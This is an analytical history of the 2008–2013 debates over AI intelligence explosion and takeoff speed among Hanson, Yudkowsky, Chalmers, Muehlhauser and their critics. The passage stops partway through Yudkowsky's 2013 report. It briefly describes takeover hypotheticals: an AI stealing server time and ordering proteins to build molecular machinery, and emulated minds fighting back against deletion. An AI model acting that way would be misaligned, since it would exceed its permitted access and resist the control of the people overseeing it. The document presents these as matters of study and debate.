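# Intelligence explosion arguments on LessWrong and at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), 2009 to 2013

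## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and its continuation to 2013

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which do the same in turn, until human intelligence is far behind. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, studied how to make advanced AI safe. From 2008 to 2013, the institute and the people around it tried to work out whether an intelligence explosion would start, how fast it would proceed, and whether it would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. The institute's best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. LessWrong, a forum about human rationality, split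 off from that blog in 2009 and continued many of its arguments.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to rest on vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. His reasoning, which Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes at length, is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
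2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did. Step 4 of his argument is logically weak because a machine could beat every human engineer and still find each successor harder to design than the last, so that the gains shrink each round. Good also didn't say how fast the process would go or give any reason to expect the gains to stay in one laboratory.

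An intelligence explosion in Good's sense differs from a general speeding-up of the economy. The science-fiction writer Vinge made this distinction when he noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of a coming "singularity" but seemed to mean ordinary technical progress. An economy can accelerate for centuries while the brains that run it stay the same. In recursive self-improvement, an AI uses its gains in ability to make further gains, in itself or in its successors. A hard takeoff, or "FOOM", is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI too fast for people to respond to. The takeoff is local if one project pulls far ahead of all others, and global if many projects advance together by trading and copying improvements.

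### Yudkowsky's closed loop

The main debate ran on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, after a first exchange that June. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Early on, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to have almost unprecedented impact and thought it would more likely than not arrive within a century. They also agreed that people might create it either by writing it by hand or by copying human brains, and that someone should already be working on making it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance at under 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

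Yudkowsky built his case on the idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities, as natural selection and human thought do. Most products of natural selection, such as cats, do not change the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that made them. A few have changed it, sex above all, and they are rare enough that biologists divide the history of life by them. Human beings invented writing and science with brains that have the same parts as the first farmers' brains. On this account, the optimizer has stayed nearly fixed throughout the history of life, and its products have improved at a quickening pace only because one good design opens the way to the next.

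An AI that understood its own code would end that arrangement. If it were given the task of finding a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it could replace its own memory algorithm with the new one and start the next task with a better mind. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $30 in three years if the owner spends the payments, but the return compounds if the owner uses them to buy more bonds.

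Yudkowsky said explicitly that a closed loop may still die out. He borrowed the quantity k from the physics of the first nuclear reactor, where it is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. In the Chicago experiment of 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. Applied figuratively to an AI, k is the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off.

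His own examples of k below 1 are among the most useful things in the debate. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Let it run on itself, let it come out 20% faster, and assume generously that the extra speed buys proportionally more optimization. The total speed then tends to

1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1.25

and the process stops at a 25% gain. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, came closer to Good's idea. It held rules of thumb, rules for inventing new rules, and rules for revising those, and it became champion at the war game Traveller without ever having played a human before. Then it ran out of steam, even with Lenat stepping in to prune its rules. Yudkowsky's diagnosis was that it lacked insight, the kind of abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems cheaper to solve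 at once.

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as a reason to expect a better AI to get above 1. Selection worked on our ancestors with roughly constant force, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Better brain designs therefore did not become steeply harder to find on the way to human level. This is evidence against one reason to doubt an explosion, but it comes from a single lineage and does not show how hard the search becomes above human level, where the explosion would have to take place.

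### Hanson's many small insights

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, keep the results secret, and expand suddenly once it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving tool set and in 1968 showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right vision, a skilled team and years of work, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought a few more key ideas would hardly have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

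Yudkowsky answered that a computer mouse "isn't recursive enough", and that things might have gone differently if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. He put the advantage from the tools at perhaps 10%, which he considered generous. Hanson asked whether anyone really believed an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that office work was irrelevant because only gains that go back into making better tools count towards k. The reply is fair, but neither man had a measurement of those gains for Engelbart's team or anyone else.

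In a 2010 post, Hanson made the same point by comparing minds to cities. He imagined brilliant theorists who discover the deep mathematics of urban value, build a super-city, and use the proceeds to take over the world. He wrote that nobody fears this "city-ularity" because cities work well by getting many details right. He thought minds were also intricate structures whose parts depend on each other and which improve best gradually.

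The dispute over examples rested on a disagreement about method. Hanson relied on concepts from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tried out on other cases over decades. Yudkowsky's concepts were mostly his own, and Hanson wanted to see them work on familiar history before trusting them to predict the future. He tested them by reasoning that if changes to the optimizer matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with those changes. He took five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago, and judged that perhaps two fitted. He thought farming fitted badly too, because few early farmers could write and writing did little for their crops.

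Yudkowsky objected that he had never meant a simple ranking. He said that changes to the optimizer are rare, and that an ordinary invention can have enormous effects if it opens up a rich new area to explore. Hanson agreed that an innovation's force depends on much more than whether it changes the optimizer. But if nearly any pattern of past growth is compatible with Yudkowsky's theory, past growth cannot be evidence for or against it. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He wanted the theory to answer only easy, qualitative questions, such as whether thinking a million times faster would speed up engineering.

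The sharpest exchange was about copying. Hanson argued that humans left chimpanzees behind because useful genes could not cross the species boundary, while farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them. He asked what barrier would keep future innovations from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that a human cannot simply adopt an improved cortical algorithm. That explains how people might fall behind machines in general, but not why one machine should outrun the rest, and Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs. Yudkowsky's case on this point depends on speed, since a lead of some weeks is decisive if an AI's whole rise in capability takes days, but means little if it takes ten years.

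### Growth modes and an economy of copied minds

Hanson was no sceptic about speed. He saw history as a series of growth modes, long periods of steady exponential growth that a much faster mode suddenly replaces. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, set out Hanson's figures:

| Growth mode | Start | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years (brain size) |
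| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years (population) |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Industry | about 1730 | 58 years at first, later about 15 |

Hanson inferred from such statistics that the world was perhaps already due for another transition, which would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by the speed-ups in the table (roughly 150-fold, 270-fold and 57-fold) gives about three to fourteen weeks, so the series supports the order of magnitude better than the exact range. The series is also short and combines data on brain size, population and economic output. Hanson gave a probability of a quarter to a half that the pattern would not continue.

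Yudkowsky objected that AI would change the causes of the pattern. Human engineers thinking at human speed produced Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer power, so nobody should extend the curve into a period when something else does the engineering. He also objected to predicting the same doubling time for every possible innovation. He guessed that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, might bring the doubling time down to seven years, but he saw no reason for it to stop falling at a month with a self-rewriting AI.

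Hanson thought the transition most likely to come first was whole brain emulation, software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think as it does. He guessed it was two to six decades away. In the scenario he imagined, dozens of groups try once a project with a 1% chance of success costs under a billion dollars. When one produces a working emulation (an "em"), investment rises sharply, and the leader is hardly more than a year ahead of its rivals. Early efficiency gains are large, but further gains are hard to find. Sales begin when an em costs less than the wages of the people it can replace, and regulators and customers take months or years to adjust. Owners can copy ems at will, so ems' wages fall towards the cost of running them, and the whole economy settles into a faster mode of growth without any single ruler.

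Shulman thought the copying pointed the other way. Let s be the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, h the project's stock of hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h · e(s)

and the project's own ems do the research. Ten times the hardware makes the same course of improvement run ten times as fast, so a government that seized a nation's server farms might leave everyone behind. The equation by itself does not settle whether progress accelerates or fades, since that depends on how e grows with s. Hanson called the argument a basic economic confusion, because an advantage in making ems is not automatically an advantage in making cheaper ones, and every other rich investor can fund research too.

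Shulman also argued that millions of identical ems whose training had gone out of date would face deletion together, and might well fight back. If owners could control them tightly enough to prevent that, he said, a state could use the same control to build a loyal em workforce and seize the world. Hanson replied that poor societies have often accepted early death without being totalitarian, and suggested replacing ems at staggered times and running them on hardware that owners could disable remotely. He did not think such ordinary repossession tools would lead to a world government.

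### Which past cases count

The disagreement over growth modes was partly about the "outside view", the practice of forecasting from similar past cases instead of from the details of the case at hand. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about this before the debate, on a futurist mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) told Hanson that no past situation resembled the coming of AI closely enough to allow an outside view of when it would arrive.

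On LessWrong the issue became factional. A user called taw argued that belief in the Singularity belongs with other beliefs in a coming new world, good or bad, none of which has yet come true. Yudkowsky's 2010 post replied to both taw and Hanson. He granted that the outside view works for homework, where the forecaster has many past cases that resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Students who expected to finish essays ten days early finished one day early, as they had the last time. With AI, he argued, everyone picks a different reference class. Taw chose beliefs in a coming new world, Hanson chose farming and industry, and Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life and the beginning of human design. He called this "reference class tennis" and preferred weak, vague predictions based on causes.

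In the comments, Hanson objected that he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to stop the discussion. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually did not try to stop it, but maintained that one post had. Hanson proposed openly comparing the rival abstractions, including what each leaves out and how well it has done before. That seems the right test, though it exposes weaknesses in both. Growth economics had a long record, but none with minds that redesign themselves, and "recursive self-improvement" had barely any record.

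### Jane Street and the 2013 book

Yudkowsky accepted some of Hanson's points. In 2008 he wrote that economists do not ask where discoveries come from, but he retracted the remark after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to the literature on endogenous growth, which models innovation as a product of the economy itself. He also accepted Hanson's list of factors that decide how far a winner pulls ahead, including information leaks and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. He added several of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input. Hanson said he did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

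Hanson and Yudkowsky eventually narrowed the question enough to put it to an audience vote at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates the event to June 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson played down his win, saying that contrarians usually do well in such contests.

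MIRI published the posts and a transcript of the evening as an ebook in 2013. The ebook also included two of Hanson's later posts, "Debating Yudkowsky" and "Foom Debate, Again". It remained in dispute whether improvements would leak between AI projects faster than any one project could compound them. A blogger at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one came, would come gradually and from many places at once, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

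## The case made to newcomers and academics, 2010 to 2012

In 2009, anyone who wanted to check Yudkowsky's argument had to assemble it from dozens of blog posts. The philosopher David Chalmers, who works mainly on consciousness, spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit that year and then gave outsiders a shorter version. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Luke Muehlhauser, who later directed the institute, followed with an FAQ and an online book for newcomers and, with his colleague Anna Salamon, a chapter for academics.

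### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers wrote "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. Within centuries, people will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will arrive within a few centuries.

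Chalmers chose these periods to be conservative. Each step also assumes there is no "defeater", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, though he said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

Chalmers supported premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will learn to emulate, and that blind evolution has already produced human intelligence once. Premise 2 depends on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary programming and machine learning are extendible, since programmers can improve almost any program, but biological reproduction is not. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because copying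 a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers therefore had to add that emulations would help people find another method that is extendible.

Premise 3 is Good's step from one machine to the next, and Chalmers named the assumption behind it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine builds a successor better by the same factor δ. A hundredfold gain then takes log 100 / log δ generations, which for δ = 1.1 is 49. Now suppose the gains halve, as in Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. The whole endless series

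1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

comes to about 1.21, and the machines never get more than 21% beyond the starting point. Both sequences open with the same 10% gain, so the first success would not tell anyone which of them had begun.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answered that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing important. This comparison is evidence that better designers make much better products, but not that those products are themselves better designers, let alone that each generation gains as much as the one before. Thorstad later centred his criticism on this point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that Chalmers's defence rests on growth assumptions without enough support.

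Chalmers also restated the argument without the word "intelligence", since many psychologists doubt that it names a single thing. His version needs only some capacity G, such as programming, that systems can use to build successors with more of it, and another capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. This is an improvement because it separates two questions that Good had treated as one. Programming ability might explode while the ability to settle a war or run a laboratory lagged well behind.

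Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea that goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years their designers work, and the designers are themselves computers that speed up with each doubling. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and an infinite number of them fit into four years. Chalmers expected physical limits to stop the series, but perhaps only far above human level.

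The journal printed 26 commentaries, some invited and some submitted. Replying to them in *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about four authors who thought a singularity likely, eleven who were sympathetic, three mild sceptics and seven firm ones. Only three of the seven engaged with the premises in detail. Hanson, one of the mild sceptics, objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because average IQ scores already rise by three points a decade and culture develops too, so humanity would reach AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that three points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best.

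### McDermott's theorem

The computer scientist Drew McDermott, one of the three, made a formal objection to premise 2. In *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) argued that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Fitting exams into a timetable without clashes is "NP-complete", meaning a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

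McDermott counted a method as extendible only if each successive program could solve, in polynomial time, every problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, with that size growing at each step. Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that an intelligence explosion does not require this. They agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but argued that people cannot solve large NP-complete problems efficiently either, so a program could vastly outperform people without doing so. Muehlhauser sent McDermott this reply and reported that McDermott accepted it.

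In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), McDermott also made a simpler objection. He called the argument for premise 3 unsound because a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series, since each machine must beat its creator by at least a fixed amount. He added that premise 2 needs a method that people can extend a little, not one they can extend for ever. Both answers are correct, but a definition cannot settle whether each machine could in fact build a successor that much better than itself, which was the point in doubt.

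### What would explode?

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, sided with Chalmers but had doubts. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked who could notice an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If engineers speed up the whole simulation, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside has slowed down. People outside see activity that soon becomes too fast to follow and may end up looking like noise, since perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants instead, each individual's intelligence stays bounded. Speed or numbers explode in these cases, but perhaps intelligence does not explode from anyone's point of view.

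This affects whether the word applies more than it affects the danger. Hutter himself observed that if the machines expand outward, turning more and more matter into computers, people will soon compete with them for resources and probably lose, whether or not they can recognise what they are competing against.

His other doubt was whether intelligence has a ceiling. With his former student Shane Legg, Hutter had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored it from 0 to 1 by averaging performance over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score. So on this definition intelligence cannot grow without limit. It can still be made to look as if it does. Take a chess program whose score I approaches 1, the score of perfect play, and measure it instead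 by

1 / (1 − I)

On the new measure, scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection. Hutter thought the original scale was more natural for chess but was unsure about the real world, where he allowed that a tiny advantage near the top might decide who survives. He doubted that humans were already close to the ceiling but could not rule it out. Chalmers had dealt with the same problem by accepting only measures that fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence, which is reasonable, though nobody has well-tested intuitions about minds far above human level. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) still puts the problem first in a list of objections collected by the computer scientist Toby Walsh.

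### An FAQ and an online book

Muehlhauser wrote his FAQ for the institute's website in 2011 and announced it on LessWrong as the *Singularity FAQ*. The later version, MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, begins with Good's definition and a list of machine successes up to 2011, when IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* It then covers Legg's definition of intelligence, possible routes to machines smarter than humans, and predictions of when they will arrive. After that, Muehlhauser describes what a superintelligence could do, and he argues that its goals might be disastrous and that neither confinement nor simple rules would keep it safe.

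Muehlhauser makes the self-improvement argument in a few sentences. It follows Good's closely, except that the machine improves itself instead of building a successor. When he asks whether an explosion might never occur, he considers global catastrophe, unspecified hidden obstacles, and the view of some philosophers that machines cannot think. He does not mention diminishing returns there, although Yudkowsky and Chalmers had both treated them as a way the process could fail.

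Muehlhauser mistakenly writes that an emulated brain running a million times faster than normal could do more thinking in one second than a person does in 31 years. A million seconds is less than twelve days, and 31 years would require a speed-up of a billion. He also reports that Chalmers gives more than even odds to an intelligence explosion by 2100, but Chalmers's paper gives those odds to human-level AI. The second mistake is worse for newcomers because it skips the disputed premises that lead from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion.

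Readers on LessWrong noticed a related fault in the first version. Its list of predictions used the word "singularity" for both Yudkowsky's expectation for 2060 and Ray Kurzweil's very different one for 2045, and Muehlhauser revised it. Another reader warned that many people did not know a simulated brain could run faster than a living one, and Muehlhauser added that circuits communicate much faster than neurons. Someone else offered corrections to nearly every other sentence.

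Muehlhauser had more room in his online book, which he began publishing in late 2011 as *Facing the Singularity*. It came out in 2013 as *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser 2013), with fifteen short chapters explaining why he had come to take the idea seriously. Most of the book is preparation. According to its contents page, the first six chapters start with his own story, continue with lessons on rationality such as "Why Spock is Not Rational", and end with "Not Built to Think About AI". The next three cover what intelligence is and how much room there is above the human level. Three more prepare the reader for bad news, and chapter 13 covers the explosion itself.

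That chapter, *Intelligence Explosion*, is a story about two spirits watching the universe. Little happens for nine billion years, then a molecule copies itself, and evolution slowly produces apes. One line of apes shares 99% of its coding DNA with chimpanzees, yet goes on to farm, write and travel into space. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign of how much a change in mental algorithms can do, and adds that a programmer can make innovations in a day that evolution could not find in billions of years. He then quotes Yudkowsky on how EURISKO stalled. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI will stall in the same way at first, and that people will have to push it along until its improvements are large enough to set off others.

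The problem is the word "until", which assumes that pushing will get an AI across the threshold. The only reason the passage gives for thinking so is the example of the apes, whose brains evolution pushed along from outside. The rest describes what would happen once an AI had crossed. The following chapter, *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, goes straight to recommending that people make safety research outpace capability research.

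### "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"

Muehlhauser opened the book by stating without qualification that machines will surpass human intelligence this century. He was more careful in a chapter he wrote with Salamon for an academic volume. They argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it comes, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

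Muehlhauser and Salamon distrusted both experts and trend lines on when AI would arrive. They reasoned partly by imagining a weighted coin tossed every year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, to decide whether AI arrives. If AI has a chance p of arriving each year, the probability of 56 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁶. The chapter gives the results for 10% and 1%, and the other values in this table come from the same formula.

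| Yearly chance of AI | Probability of 56 years without it | Probability of AI in the 88 years to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 57% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 8% |

Half a century of failure is therefore strong evidence against the early optimists but hardly any evidence against a 1% chance of success each year, and it fits a 0.1% chance even better. The coin example doesn't settle the first claim, so the case for "substantial" has to rest on the factors that Muehlhauser and Salamon thought might speed research up, such as cheaper hardware, better algorithms, larger datasets and economic incentives. They weighed these against factors that might slow it, including the end of Moore's law and the exhaustion of easy discoveries. Muehlhauser posted the draft on LessWrong for comment in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*. One reader could not see how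 the conclusion followed from this discussion, and another wanted a probability distribution instead of a phrase.

The argument for the second claim begins with the advantages a digital mind would have over a brain. Its hardware can fill a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit in a skull. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and neurons fire so slowly that a brain cannot quickly do anything that takes more than about a hundred steps in sequence. Programmers can copy a digital mind onto any spare computer, edit it and test the result, and give all the copies the same goals so that they cooperate. A digital mind might also reason with fewer of the biases that psychologists find in people.

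One LessWrong reader pointed out that identical researchers would follow up the same references and dismiss the same ideas, so that "a billion einsteins might ignore quantum physics". Copying would still be an advantage, but a billion copies would be worth less than a billion different researchers of equal talent. Other readers noticed a problem with the chapter's definition of intelligence as the power to achieve goals across many domains, divided by the resources used. On a literal reading, a machine that gets more done by adding hardware has not become more intelligent, although hardware is arguably its greatest advantage. One of them proposed comparing agents with the same set of available actions, so that a larger brain would count towards intelligence but a larger bank account would not.

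Muehlhauser and Salamon next used an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro to explain why an AI would improve itself. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more intelligence, so a system with almost any goal has a motive to become more intelligent. Once an AI is better than people at designing AI, this motive may start a feedback loop in which the machine "improves the intelligence that does the improving". A reader of the draft thought this part built a lot of speculation on little evidence. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding later cited a different objection from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out that engineers already use each generation of technology to build the next, so the loop is less new than it sounds. A LessWrong commenter similarly insisted that the intelligence explosion had been going on for thousands of years.

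A footnote in the chapter explains why the last stage might still be unlike the earlier ones. Let f be the share of research work that machines have taken over, measured by the time it used to take, and assume that they now do it in no time at all. Research as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

Going from 50% automated to 51% raises the factor from 2 to 2.04, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100. Steady progress in automation could therefore produce a sudden jump at the end, as the last human bottleneck disappears.

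The result depends heavily on the assumption that machines do their share in "no time at all". If they are only ten times faster than people, the factor is 1 / (1 − f + f/10), and automating 99% of the work instead of 98% raises it from 8.5 to 9.2. Machines would be slowed in this way if they had to wait for a week-long experiment or for a factory to produce chips. The last few per cent may also be the hardest to automate. The footnote is best read as describing what a fast takeoff would require.

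Muehlhauser and Salamon declined to say how quickly an intelligence explosion would proceed, or whether it would happen inside one project or across many. These were the two questions that had divided Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008. The claim they defended was therefore much weaker than FOOM and easier to believe. LessWrong's wiki page *Intelligence explosion* overstates their chapter's conclusion when it says that AI above human level will "almost certainly" lead to an explosion.

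### Hanson's comment and Karnofsky's critique

*Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, printed Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter with a two-page comment by Hanson, who said little about whether an explosion would occur. He argued that their worry had little to do with machines, and he quoted their warning about AI with "descendants" in place of "machines". In his account, human capacities have grown at an accelerating rate and values have changed faster as capacities did, so people share more of their lives with younger generations who are more powerful and want different things. He said that parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success, and he compared people who would hold back growth until they could guarantee their successors' values to political totalitarians.

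Hanson's comparison of AIs to children leaves out a difference that the chapter relies on, which is that children inherit most of their nature from their parents, while an AI need not inherit any. But he recognized that the remedy required either that every team building AI agree to use good values, or that the first to succeed use them and then stop all the others. The second option requires the local takeoff that Muehlhauser and Salamon had declined to argue for. Hanson was wary of the power this would require, though he conceded that the approach belonged among the possible responses.

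Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether there would be a sudden takeoff. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a long LessWrong post of May 2012 on whether the institute deserved donations, he noted that computers already surpassed people in some domains and that the number of such domains was growing steadily. He thought the institute's work on friendly goals mattered only if there was a sudden jump from these specialised systems to one that was superior in everything, and he had seen no public argument for that jump. If specialised systems came first, they might change the world so much that any theory of friendly goals written in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

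Karnofsky also distinguished agents from tools. Both work out which action would best serve some purpose, but an agent then carries it out, while a tool, like Google Maps, shows its user the answer and the alternatives. The distinction matters for takeoff because the chapter's feedback loop depends on the machine's own motive to improve itself, and a tool has no such motive. People could still use a tool to design its successor, but they would remain a bottleneck of the kind described in the footnote. If reviewing designs takes up 2% of the original research time, the work can never go more than 50 times faster.

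Yudkowsky replied in June, addressing only tool AI. He noted that neither Good nor the leading AI textbook had treated it as the obvious answer to the danger, and argued that a machine able to plan far better than people would produce plans whose consequences its users could not check. Muehlhauser's reply in July was mostly about the institute as an organisation. Neither man gave Karnofsky the argument he had asked for that the jump would be sudden.

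## The 2013 report: does intelligence pay for more intelligence?

In April 2013, Yudkowsky published the argument Karnofsky had asked for, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013). He asked how much further ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it has to improve AI, whether through more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He called these gains the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Chalmers had assumed an answer in his proportionality thesis, and Yudkowsky wanted to know whether the historical record supported one. In its notice *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, MIRI presented the 93-page paper as an open problem in its research programme, though Yudkowsky defends his own answer in about half of it.

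### The reactor and three futures

Yudkowsky returned to his 2008 reactor comparison and added that about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of fission products. For the prompt neutrons alone, the reactor's k was 1.0006 × 0.994 = 0.9946. This is below the threshold of 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

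Speed therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. For an AI, the equivalent of the late neutrons is anything slow that an improvement has to wait for, such as a new chip factory. An AI that rewrites its own code or rents more servers hardly has to wait. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% an hour. With hourly reinvestment, the second grows about 6,300-fold in a year.

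He described three futures. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because most searches get exponentially harder. Suppose an amount of work w yields an improvement of log(w), which the AI adds to its work before trying again. The yields are

log(w), log(w + log(w)), log(w + log(w + log(w))), …

For w = 1,000, with logarithms to base 10, they come to 3, 3.0013009 and 3.0013015, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. Engineers in this future could build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would do only logarithmically more than one, and people would remain cheaper to employ.

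An early draft used a different series, log(w) + log(log(w)) + …. A reader commenting on *New report*, Yudkowsky's LessWrong announcement, noticed that this series breaks down. Starting from 1,000, the terms are 3, 0.48 and −0.32, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The reader also asked what units the work was in. The choice of units affects how much an AI gains, but the gains still level off. For example, if each unit of yield counts as a thousand units of work, the series is 3,000, 3,602, 3,663 and so on.

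In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1, as it already is for the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress in AI. Growth speeds up as machines take over more of the work, perhaps to the doubling times Hanson had forecast, and people have some chance to react. In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, prompt k is well above 1. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that rewrites its software, buys or steals server time, and learns to predict how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular machinery and faster computers.

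Growth curves differ widely across the historical record. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in its rating, which looks like sharply diminishing returns. But Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Better algorithms more than made up for the weaker hardware, although people wrote those algorithms. Intel spent exponentially more on research and got exponentially better chips. Yudkowsky concluded that these cases involve different kinds of investment, and that a theory should explain all of them by their causes instead of choosing one as the model for AI.

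### The Lucas critique and Moore's law

He took his argument for relying on causes rather than trends from the economist Robert Lucas. The Phillips curve describes a trade-off in which lower unemployment comes with higher inflation. Economists had observed it while the US Federal Reserve was holding inflation down. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect higher inflation, and the curve shifted. In 1976 Lucas argued that forecasts of a new policy's effects must rest on things the policy does not change, such as preferences, technology and resource limits.

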